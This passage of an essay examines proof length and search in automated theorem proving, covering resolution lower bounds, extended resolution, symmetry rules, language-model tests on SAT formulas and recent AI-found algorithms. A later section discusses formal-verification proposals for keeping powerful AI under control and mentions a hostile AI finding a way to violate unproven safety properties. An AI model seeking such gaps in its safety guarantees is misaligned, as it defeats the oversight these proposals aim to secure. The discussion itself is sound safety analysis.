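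Gu and colleagues applied it to proofs from provers trained by reinforcement learning. It reduced proof length by 87% on miniF2F, 57% on PutnamBench and 49% on Seed-Prover's solutions to the 2025 IMO. The simplified proofs also took less time to check, and training a prover on them improved its performance, so shortening old proofs can reduce the computation needed for later searches.

A proof with L steps shows that the shortest proof has at most L steps. Showing that no shorter proof exists requires ruling out every possible one, which a failed attempt at shortening doesn't do. The lengths of the new proofs in these tests are likewise only upper bounds on the shortest possible length.

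A computer can find a shortest refutation of a tiny Boolean formula. Sidorov and colleagues describe a method by Tomáš Peitl and Stefan Szeider that builds a second formula, which is satisfiable exactly when the first has a refutation of length s. A SAT solver tries increasing values of s, and each UNSAT answer rules out one length, so the first SAT answer gives a shortest refutation. The method works only for formulas with up to about a dozen clauses.

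Sidorov and colleagues developed a branch-and-bound search for the shortest refutation that can return a shorter one before it finds the shortest. On unsatisfiable formulas from the 2002 SAT Competition, it shortened the solver's refutations by 30% to 60%, so the originals were at least 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as necessary. The method works reliably only up to about a million steps. Nobody has a useful lower bound on the length of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

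### What a line of Lean contains

Line count is a poor measure of proof length because a single tactic can generate thousands of steps. Replacing ten explicit steps with one powerful tactic shortens the file but may lengthen the proof that the kernel checks. Moving half of the compact edition into mathlib would halve the edition's line count, but a full check from the axioms would take just as long.

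Compilation time is also a flawed measure of proof length, because compiling includes running all the tactics, many of which search for the steps they produce. Jay reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker called nanoda, which only has to read the finished steps, accepted the exported proof in under 28 minutes, though the machines may have differed. Counting the finished steps would measure length better than counting lines or timing compilation, but the count would still depend on how the proof uses definitions.

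A proof system that allows definitions can have much shorter proofs than one that doesn't. Suppose the first of 30 definitions uses some expression twice, and each later definition uses the previous one twice. The definitions fit on 30 lines, but fully expanding the last one produces 2^30, or about a billion, copies of the expression.

### Pigeonholes with new variables

Resolution does not allow definitions, and Haken's exponential lower bound for pigeonhole formulas applies only without them. Extended resolution adds one rule, which lets a proof introduce a new variable at any point, along with clauses that make it equivalent to some combination of existing variables. In 1976 Stephen Cook gave polynomial-length refutations of the same pigeonhole formulas in this system. The added clauses cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because every assignment of the old variables determines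 a suitable value for the new one.

Cook's idea is to turn an arrangement of n pigeons in n − 1 holes into one of n − 1 pigeons in n − 2 holes. The last pigeon leaves. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves into the hole that the last pigeon has left. Write p(i, j) for "pigeon i sits in hole j" and q(i, j) for the same statement after the move. Then

q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, n − 1) and p(n, j)).

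With three pigeons and two holes, only hole 1 remains after the move. The new variables are q1 for pigeon 1 and q2 for pigeon 2. Writing p12 for p(1, 2) and so on, the definition of q1 includes the clauses (not p11 or q1) and (not p12 or not p31 or q1). The refutation derives that pigeon 1 still has a hole:

1. (p12 or q1), from (p11 or p12) and (not p11 or q1)
2. (not p12 or p31), from (p31 or p32) and (not p12 or not p32)
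3. (not p12 or q1), from 2 and (not p12 or not p31 or q1)
4. (q1), from 1 and 3

The same steps with pigeons 1 and 2 exchanged give (q2). The proof must still show that q1 and q2 cannot both be true. If pigeon 3 was in hole 1, pigeons 1 and 2 were not, so both must have come from hole 2, which the formula forbids. If pigeon 3 was not in hole 1, no pigeon moved into it, so pigeons 1 and 2 were both there from the start, which the formula also forbids. Resolution derives (not q1 or not q2) from these two cases, and combining that clause with (q1) and (q2) gives the empty clause.

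For larger n, the refutation repeats the move until two pigeons and one hole are left. Each round derives about n³/2 clauses that rule out two pigeons sharing a hole, and each clause takes a limited number of steps, so the whole refutation grows roughly as n⁴. For 10,000 pigeons, its size is 10^16 times a modest constant, whereas a resolution refutation needs at least 2^500 clauses, or about 10^150.

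Cook could write a short refutation because he knew which variables to define. A program without that knowledge has to search for them. The formula for ten pigeons has 90 variables, which allow about 16,000 definitions of the form "a or b", where a and b are literals. Each new variable adds options for the next definition, and the first few may be useless until the rest are in place. Extended resolution therefore removes the exponential lower bound but gives the program far more steps to choose from.

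Lean can express the principle for every n at once. With mathlib, the proof takes one line after the statement:

```
example (n : ℕ) (f : Fin (n + 1) → Fin n) :
    ∃ i j, i ≠ j ∧ f i = f j :=
  Fintype.exists_ne_map_eq_of_card_lt f (by simp)
```

Here Fin n is a type with n elements, and f assigns a hole to each pigeon. The theorem is that two different pigeons share a hole whenever there is one more pigeon than holes. The last line applies mathlib's version of the pigeonhole principle, and simp proves that n is less than n + 1.

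Without the library lemma, one could prove the theorem by induction, using Cook's move as the step from one size to the next. Induction covers all sizes with one general step, while an extended resolution proof must contain that step written out for each size. The Lean theorem is about functions, so using it to refute a particular Boolean formula also requires showing that any satisfying assignment would define such a function, for example by choosing the first hole listed for each pigeon.

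### Copying steps by symmetry

In the three-pigeon example, the derivation of (q2) repeats that of (q1) with the names of the pigeons exchanged. A symmetry rule replaces such a repeated derivation with a single step. In the version Gaevoy uses, once a clause A has been derived from some other clauses, a renamed copy of A can be added immediately if the same renaming of variables turns those other clauses into clauses that are already available. The proof records the renaming, so a checker can confirm the step quickly.

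Gaevoy studied proofs that may use only symmetries that move a limited number of variables. In the usual pigeonhole formula, exchanging two pigeons moves two variables for every hole, so the size of the symmetry grows with the formula. The binary version writes each pigeon's hole number in binary. With 1,024 holes, a pigeon has ten variables instead of 1,024, and exchanging two pigeons moves only 20 variables.

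Resolution also needs exponentially long refutations of this binary version, but Gaevoy shows that these smaller exchanges allow polynomial-length ones. With five pigeons and four holes numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, at least three pigeons must share the first digit, which puts them in two holes. Two of those three must then share the second digit, so they are in the same hole. By symmetry, the proof only has to cover one choice of three pigeons, because the other choices are copies of it.

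Gaevoy's other example uses Tseitin formulas, which are about parity. Each line between two points in a graph has a Boolean variable, and for each point the formula requires either an even or an odd number of its lines to be true. If an odd number of points have an odd requirement, the formula for a connected graph is UNSAT. Adding up the true lines at every point counts each one twice, so the total has to be even, but the requirements make it odd.

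The smallest useful example is a triangle with lines x, y and z:

- x + y is odd;
- y + z is even;
- x + z is even.

Adding the left-hand sides gives 2(x + y + z), which is even, but the right-hand sides add up to an odd number. A proof system that can add parity equations needs only V − 1 additions to refute the formula for a graph with V points. Resolution works with clauses instead, and on many graphs its refutations grow exponentially.

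Flipping the values of x, y and z together changes two lines at each corner, so every parity stays the same. This symmetry involves only three variables. A grid made of triangles has many such symmetries, and Gaevoy uses them to build polynomial-length refutations of Tseitin formulas on grids. These formulas are exponentially hard for resolution and for constant-depth Frege, a much stronger family of systems. By contrast, Gaevoy proves that symmetries of the whole formula that move only one variable add no significant power to resolution.

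The program still has to find the symmetries. Small ones are easier to detect, which is partly why Gaevoy studied them. In some applications, such as checking a circuit over many time steps, the software that writes the formula already has its symmetries and can pass them to the solver. The solver can then use a stronger proof system with little extra search.

### Language models on parity formulas

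A language model is not limited to resolution steps, so it could in principle find a parity or counting argument that a CDCL solver cannot express briefly. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested whether formulas that are hard for solvers are also hard for language models.

The main comparison uses Tseitin formulas on two kinds of graph. Resolution needs exponentially long refutations on expanders, in which every group of points has many lines leading out of it, but polynomial refutations exist on ladders, which are two parallel paths joined by rungs. Verma kept the number of clauses per variable almost equal, so density alone could not distinguish the two kinds. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose needed a median of 5,550 conflicts on expanders and 117 on ladders. Adding parity equations would refute either kind in about 40 steps.

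Verma gave each model 243 formulas as lists of clauses and asked only whether each was satisfiable. A missing answer counted as wrong. This table gives the share of correct answers:

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, SAT | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Tseitin on expanders, UNSAT | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Tseitin on ladders, UNSAT | 38% | 22% | 47% |
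| Random, UNSAT | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole, UNSAT (three formulas) | 100% | 33% | 100% |

Two models did better on ladders, as expected from the solver results, but Llama 4 did much worse on them. With the three models pooled, the gap was 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dense random formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose but among the hardest for every model. Verma left a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, out of the main results because it gave no usable answer on 78% of the formulas.

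The low scores are evidence that the models did not find the parity argument. That argument works equally well on expanders and ladders, so a model that used it reliably would have answered nearly all the Tseitin formulas correctly. The two Llama models almost always gave an answer, but they scored between 18% and 53% on both kinds of Tseitin formula. Even a high score would not have proved that a model found the argument, because a model can get every unsatisfiable formula right by always answering "UNSAT".

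Verma tested whether Llama 3.3 had found the counting argument when it scored perfectly on pigeonhole formulas. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which changes neither the answer nor the length of the shortest refutation. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% across five sizes of formula, with 15 shuffled versions of each. The model had probably relied on the familiar order of the clauses. Recognising pigeons and holes in a shuffled list is harder, but it is part of finding the argument in an unfamiliar formula.

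Verma also compared satisfiable formulas that look like pigeonhole formulas with satisfiable random ones. Llama 3.3 wrongly labeled 19% of the lookalikes unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of the random formulas. Llama 4 showed almost no difference.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) required actual proofs. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks, including writing, checking and completing short formal proofs, mostly in propositional logic. A program checks the results. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. None of the 24 models tested solved the most difficult tasks.

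The models often wrote proofs containing a false step, but rejected that step when asked about it alone. Checking each step during the search, as the Lean provers do, would catch such errors early. However, Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose tasks for how well they separate strong models from weak ones, so the scores don't show how well models handle formulas that have long resolution refutations.

Both tests also used older models than the recent trials on open problems. A more informative experiment would require a current model to refute shuffled pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas with proofs that Lean accepts. The length of each proof would show whether the model had found the short argument, and the model's total output would measure how much it had searched.

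### The 200-terabyte proof

Some theorems with large computer proofs have no known short proof in any system. The best-known example is that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be split into two groups without a Pythagorean triple in one of them. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found a 200-terabyte proof of this in 2016. They used a look-ahead solver to divide the problem into very many cases and a CDCL solver to close each one. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and relied on branching rules they designed for this problem.

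They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate, nearly 3,000 times smaller than the proof. It contains enough information to regenerate the full proof, but checking it is slow because it requires repeating much of the solver's work.

The problem's two groups are interchangeable, but using this symmetry only halves the work. Nobody has found a counting or parity argument like those for pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas, or proved that one is impossible, so 200 terabytes is only an upper bound on the size of the shortest proof. Heule's later proof about a related problem, Schur Number Five, takes up about two petabytes, which is also only an upper bound.

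A mathematician might one day prove without a computer that some range of numbers has no such split. That proof could be short, but it would not necessarily show that the splits first become impossible at 7,825. The exact threshold may depend on numerical coincidences that no general argument covers.

### Short witnesses for random formulas

Random formulas with three literals per clause have no designed structure, so they are a natural place to look for claims without short proofs. In 2002 the computer scientist Uriel Feige hypothesized that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most of these formulas without ever wrongly refuting a satisfiable one. The hypothesis applies to formulas with n variables and Δn clauses, where Δ is a constant, however large.

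Without the second condition, a program that always outputs "UNSAT" would count as a refutation algorithm at high ratios. Feige used the hypothesis to show that several optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

But when the number of clauses exceeds a constant times n^1.5, polynomial-time algorithms can refute almost all random formulas, using the eigenvalues of matrices built from the clauses. Resolution still has no polynomial-length refutations somewhat below this density. But in 2006 Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek proved that almost all formulas with more than a constant times n^1.4 clauses have polynomial-size witnesses of unsatisfiability, which a computer can check in polynomial time.

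Their witness works by assuming that some assignment satisfies every clause, then counting true literals:

1. In a random formula, each variable appears about as often with "not" as without. Any assignment therefore makes about half of all the literals true, or about 1.5 per clause on average.
2. An eigenvalue calculation shows that, under any assignment, at most about three quarters of the clauses contain both a true and a false literal. Since no clause is entirely false, at least about a quarter must have three true literals.
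3. If a quarter of the clauses have three true literals and the rest have one, the average is already 1.5. That leaves almost no room for clauses with exactly two, so nearly every clause has an odd number of true literals.
4. "An odd number of true literals" is a parity equation. The witness lists many small groups of clauses whose parity equations contradict each other, as in a Tseitin formula. Each group must contain at least one clause with exactly two true literals.
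5. If there are enough groups and they overlap little, they require more such clauses than step 3 allows. The satisfying assignment therefore cannot exist.

A computer can do the calculations in steps 1 and 2 directly from the formula. The difficult part is finding the groups in step 4, each of which may contain around n^0.2 clauses. Feige, Kim and Ofek gave an algorithm that finds a witness in time 2^O(n^0.2 log n), far less than it would take to try all 2^n assignments. This time still grows faster than any polynomial in n.

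For a formula with 100,000 variables, n^1.4 is 10 million clauses and n^1.5 is about 32 million. Between these clause counts, witnesses of moderate size exist, but searching for one takes on the order of n^(n^0.2) steps, which is 100,000^10, or 10^50. These figures ignore constant factors, which could change them greatly. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for this range, although nobody has proved that one is impossible.

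Sebastian Müller and Iddo Tzameret later turned the witnesses into polynomial-length refutations in a fairly standard proof system, a version of the textbook-style logic Frege whose lines can express counting. As with the pigeonhole formulas, the ability to count avoids the exponential lower bound that applies to resolution, but here the proof that short refutations exist does not provide a fast way to find them.

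No one knows whether most unsatisfiable formulas have short witnesses at the constant ratios in Feige's hypothesis. If they have none in any proof system, the hypothesis is true, because the record of a fast, correct refutation algorithm's run would itself be a short witness. The hypothesis could also be true if short witnesses exist but no algorithm finds them quickly, so proving it would not be enough to show that these formulas have no short witnesses.

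## Whether these results carry over to instances without short proofs

AI systems have made many proofs much easier to find, mostly by reducing search overhead, the number of steps searched per step of the shortest proof. The length of the shortest proof limits these savings. If better guidance cuts the overhead from a million to 1, a claim whose shortest proof has 10^9 steps requires a search of 10^9 steps instead of 10^15. For a claim whose shortest proof has 10^30 steps, the search falls from 10^36 steps to 10^30, which is still far too many for any computer. Whether AI systems could eventually prove any true claim therefore depends on how long the shortest proofs of unsolved claims are, and the record of AI successes and failures contains little information about that.

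### Successes sample only claims with short proofs

A system solves a problem by writing down a proof, so every solved problem has a proof short enough to write. Suppose there are two collections of 100 true conjectures. In the first, every conjecture has a proof of under a million lines. In the second, only 30 do, and the other 70 need at least 10^20 lines. If a system proves 25 conjectures from each, the results look the same. They show only that at least 25 conjectures in each collection have proofs of manageable length.

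Real trials have the same limitation. Adamczewski estimates from Claude Fable 5's result on 100 OEIS conjectures that the best models would resolve about 216 of the full set of 492 at $200 each. Those 216 would all have proofs or disproofs that a model could write within that budget, while the other 276 might or might not. If a better model later resolves 50 more, those 50 will also have manageable proofs, but this won't show whether the rest do. The same limitation applies to famous problems. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for more than 160 years, but it has a proof that fits into about 76,000 lines of Lean.

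The experiments on random Boolean formulas come closest to a direct test, because almost all large unsatisfiable ones provably lack short resolution refutations. Learned guidance reduced the number of decisions on these formulas but did not slow the growth in decisions as the formulas got larger. Even this evidence is limited, since the largest test formulas had only 400 variables.

### How much a failed search shows

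A failed search can at least raise the probability that no short proof exists. "No short proofs" describes a growing family of claims, so for a single claim "short" has to mean something fixed, such as under a million lines. Let p be the probability that a run finds a short proof if there is one. The run then fails with probability 1 − p if a short proof exists, and with certainty if none does. By Bayes' rule, a failure changes the odds that no short proof exists as follows:

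odds after = odds before × 1/(1 − p).

Here are the results for two values of p, starting from a 50% probability that no short proof exists:

| p | Factor per failure | Probability after one failure | Independent failures needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.03 | 50.8% | 97 |
| 0.44 | 1.79 | 64.1% | 6 |

The two values are the success rates of GPT-6 Astra on the hard Erdős problems and of Claude Fable 5 on the OEIS conjectures. They are only illustrative, because a success rate depends on how many of the conjectures have short proofs as well as on p. If only half the OEIS conjectures had one, a 44% success rate would mean that the model found 88% of the short proofs, and a failure would multiply the odds by 8.3.

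The last column also assumes that attempts are independent, but the repeated attempts at the Erdős problems were not. Suppose a model always finds the short proofs of 44% of the provable conjectures and never finds those of the other 56%. The first failure still raises the probability from 50% to 64%, but further failures don't change it, because the model will fail on that conjecture every time.

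On problems with known proofs, one can measure p directly. With its largest budget, AlphaProof solved about 20% of the combinatorics problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. By the formula, a failure on one of them would multiply the odds that no short proof exists by 1.25, although people had already proved every one. (The Lean proofs may be longer than the human ones.)

When p is small, a failed search is only weak evidence that no short proof exists. The same is true of failed attempts by people. Adamczewski and Bloom trace Erdős problem 1 to 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set, and Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be. The nine decades without a solution were therefore poor evidence that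 every solution was long.

### Structure in real problems

One argument for carrying the results over is that the known lower bounds on proof length concern specially built or random formulas, while the formulas engineers want to refute come from circuits and programs. Solvers already handle many of these, and learned guidance reduced search by the largest amount on the most structured formulas, so perhaps nearly every claim that matters in practice has a short proof.

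That may well be true, but it would mean that claims without short proofs seldom come up, not that AI can prove them. Structure also doesn't guarantee a short proof. Pigeonhole formulas are extremely regular but still need exponentially long resolution refutations, because resolution has no short way to express counting. Some practical problems are designed to lack useful structure. Cipher designers try to make the output look random, so proving that no key turns one given message into another may require something close to a search through all the keys.

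### New lemmas and new proof systems

AI might also discover lemmas or whole proof systems that people have missed. Within a fixed system, a lemma is part of the proof that uses it, so no lemma can bring the length below that of the shortest proof. A new system can allow shorter proofs. For instance, allowing definitions shortens the pigeonhole refutations from exponential to polynomial length.

For someone who already uses Lean, the possible gain is smaller. Suppose that an AI invents a system S and proves in Lean that S never refutes a satisfiable formula. Anyone with a refutation in S can then turn it into a Lean proof:

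1. Cite the theorem that S is sound.
2. Run S's proof checker inside Lean on the refutation.
3. Conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable.

The checker for S runs in polynomial time, so the Lean proof, including the kernel's computation, is at most polynomially longer than the refutation in S. S could still make proofs easier to find, and its proofs could be exponentially shorter than resolution proofs. But for its proofs to be more than polynomially shorter than Lean's, S would need rules that Lean cannot prove sound, and people would need other reasons to trust those rules.

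Lean may already be strong enough to give every unsatisfiable Boolean formula a polynomial-length proof of unsatisfiability. The lower bounds for resolution do not rule this out, because they do not apply to Lean.

### Choosing what to prove

Engineers can often avoid long proofs by changing the system or the claim, for example by training a neural network to be verifiable. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose doing this for all powerful AI. Hardware would run only software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification, so the lack of a short proof would reduce usefulness but not safety.

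They expect AI to find these proofs with little computation. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so they suggest splitting each proof into subgoals. If a proof of length 2n splits into two equal parts, the search can cover 2^n + 2^n candidates instead of 2^(2n). With n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. As with the Lean provers, this requires a good plan and does not shorten the proof. If a proof of 10^30 steps is divided into a million equal lemmas, each lemma still has 10^24 steps.

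Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a hostile AI may find it. But the theorem puts no limit on the proof's length. A device with 300 bits of memory has about 10^90 possible states, and for some properties the shortest proof might have to go through a large share of them. Such a device would be safe even though nobody could write down the proof. Failure to find a proof is therefore not evidence of a flaw unless there is reason to expect a short proof.

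Tegmark and Omohundro propose not building such devices. They expect that deployed software will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, extract them from the trained networks and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof. It is unclear whether this is possible for the most capable models. They acknowledge that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code may need to be at least as intelligent as a person, but hope that a second AI with full access to the trained network could do the extraction instead. If the resulting code is as complicated as the network, its proof may be as long as one for the network itself.

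Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, plan for cases where a proof is out of reach. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10:

- Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic kinds of testing.
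- Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever.
- Level 8 can stop at any time and report how much it has not yet covered.
- Level 9 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold in the world model. A formal proof that failure is impossible belongs here.
- Level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check themselves.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Reaching it currently takes a lot of specialised work even for simple software properties, but they expect AI to automate much of this work. When the verifier cannot find a proof, they accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the bound becomes more accurate with more computation.

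Such a bound replaces the original claim with a weaker one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, so its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is not certain, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still pass the test 37% of the time. The estimate also assumes that later driving resembles the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing is likely to be inadequate against an adversary looking for the rare input that causes a failure.

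### Too long to prove or too hard to state

The forecasts about theorem proving have held up well. The best-known criticism of these proposals concerns other steps. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that AI is likely to help with finding proofs and describes five limitations, none of which is proof length:

1. Proofs apply to mathematical models, which only approximate the physical world.
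2. The most serious threats are too complex to model.
3. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.
4. AI is unlikely to solve these modelling problems before the threats arrive.
5. Someone would still have to check that a physical machine matches the one in the proof.

Dickson uses the example of proving that a DNA sequence cannot harm people to show how far away the necessary models are. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an illness can last for years. Dickson also notes that the tool used to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software for internal bugs guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so making proofs easier to produce would not address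 the other 80%.

In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. That is a good answer to worries about proof length, but another commenter doubted that it helps with specification. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder even to state that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet.

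In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised a similar objection to the proposal to verify DNA, saying that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software tools but thinks that using them in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This is a serious problem for the strategy of choosing systems that are easy to verify, because if they perform worse, companies have a reason to build systems that are harder to verify.

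Some objections do concern the difficulty of proof. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The paper presents this as an intuition, without a lower bound on the difficulty. A system's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. A program with a billion lines may have a very short proof that it never sends an email, if it contains no code for using a network.

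A critic commenting on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, objected more specifically that useful over-approximations are not feasible. An over-approximation is a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do and some things it cannot. If it is too loose, it allows disasters that could never happen, so the verifier cannot prove safety. Tightening it usually means splitting the problem into more cases, as with the relaxed ReLUs in neural network verification. The objection is therefore partly about specification, since the model has to cover the real system, and partly about proof length.

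Another commenter thought the plans for securing software were worth keeping, and Dalrymple's programme, funded by the British government research agency ARIA, has since moved in that direction. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), its director said the programme had abandoned selecting a team for one planned research track and widened another into a general toolkit that includes software and hardware verification. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. Programs and chips follow rules that people wrote down exactly, so they are usually easier to specify than biological systems. As specification gets easier, finding and writing the proof becomes a larger part of the remaining difficulty.

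### Two conjectured limits that fell

Some limits on computation are conjectures, and AI has begun to refute them. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two that researchers had used for decades. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. The two conjectures were that no algorithm could lower either exponent, but the new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

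The method uses connections that researchers had established to show that other problems were hard:

1. Both problems reduce to a question about a graph with two large groups of points and one small group. For many chosen pairs of points from the two large groups, does the pair share a neighbour in the small group?
2. Answering this amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices.
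3. A method published by Don Coppersmith in 1982 computes all the entries by splitting the task repeatedly into smaller products. The new algorithm follows only the branches that contribute to the selected entries.
4. The selected entries share many of these branches, so the total work is less than it would take even to write down the full product.

An internal Anthropic model found this algorithm while working on a different task, checking and improving some cryptographic constructions. It produced 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result. They had earlier tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed. This is another case in which experts' failures were weak evidence that no solution existed.

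The refutation matters for theory, but the direct saving is tiny. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2%. Halving the number of steps would require an input of about 10^376 numbers. Both figures ignore the algorithm's enormous constant factors.

The new 3SUM algorithm also did not reveal any shorter proofs. Carmosino and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that a checker can confirm a "no" answer to 3SUM in about n^1.5 steps, given a suitable certificate. The certificate contains a prime number q for which relatively few triples add up to a multiple of q, along with a list of those triples. The checker uses fast multiplication to count all such triples at once, which confirms that the list is complete, and then verifies that none of the listed triples adds up to zero. The new algorithm brings the search time slightly closer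 to this checking time, but its exponent of 1.9992 is still well above 1.5.

### Why proved limits cannot fall in the same way

The 3SUM hypothesis was an unproved statement about all possible algorithms, so a single faster algorithm was enough to refute it. Haken's theorem also covers every possible case, in this case every resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formulas, but it has a proof. An AI could find a refutation shorter than the theorem's lower bound only if that proof contained an error, which is very unlikely because several independent arguments give exponential lower bounds for the same formulas.

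The proved lower bounds for shortest paths and 3SUM also still hold after the new algorithms. A theorem from 1970 shows that a shortest-paths program that can only add lengths and take minimums needs about n³ operations. The 3SUM bound applies to algorithms that can examine the numbers only by testing simple combinations of three of them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that their algorithms fall outside these restricted models because the algorithms remove the original weights and then multiply matrices of whole numbers. Similarly, Haken's theorem does not cover extended resolution.

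### The exponential time hypotheses and coNP

The October paper did not affect the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm for SAT is substantially faster than trying all 2^n assignments. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also describe a stronger version, in which even checking a certificate that a formula is UNSAT takes about 2^n steps in the worst case. By late November, Aaronson reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had also refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both stronger hypotheses imply the ordinary one, so they are false as well.

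This refutation means that for any δ above zero, some algorithm takes about 2^(δn) steps to decide whether a formula with n variables and three literals per clause is satisfiable. The record of a correct algorithm's run is a proof, so every unsatisfiable formula of this kind has a proof of about that length in some system. With n = 1,000, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the bound from 2^100 to 2^10 steps, ignoring constant factors, which could be enormous. For small enough δ, these records cannot be resolution proofs, because random formulas of this kind still need exponentially long ones.

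AI has thus helped overturn a conjectured limit on proof length as well as on search. The new bound can still grow faster than any polynomial, so it leaves open whether NP equals coNP. If the two classes differ, no proof system, including one invented by an AI, can have short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas.
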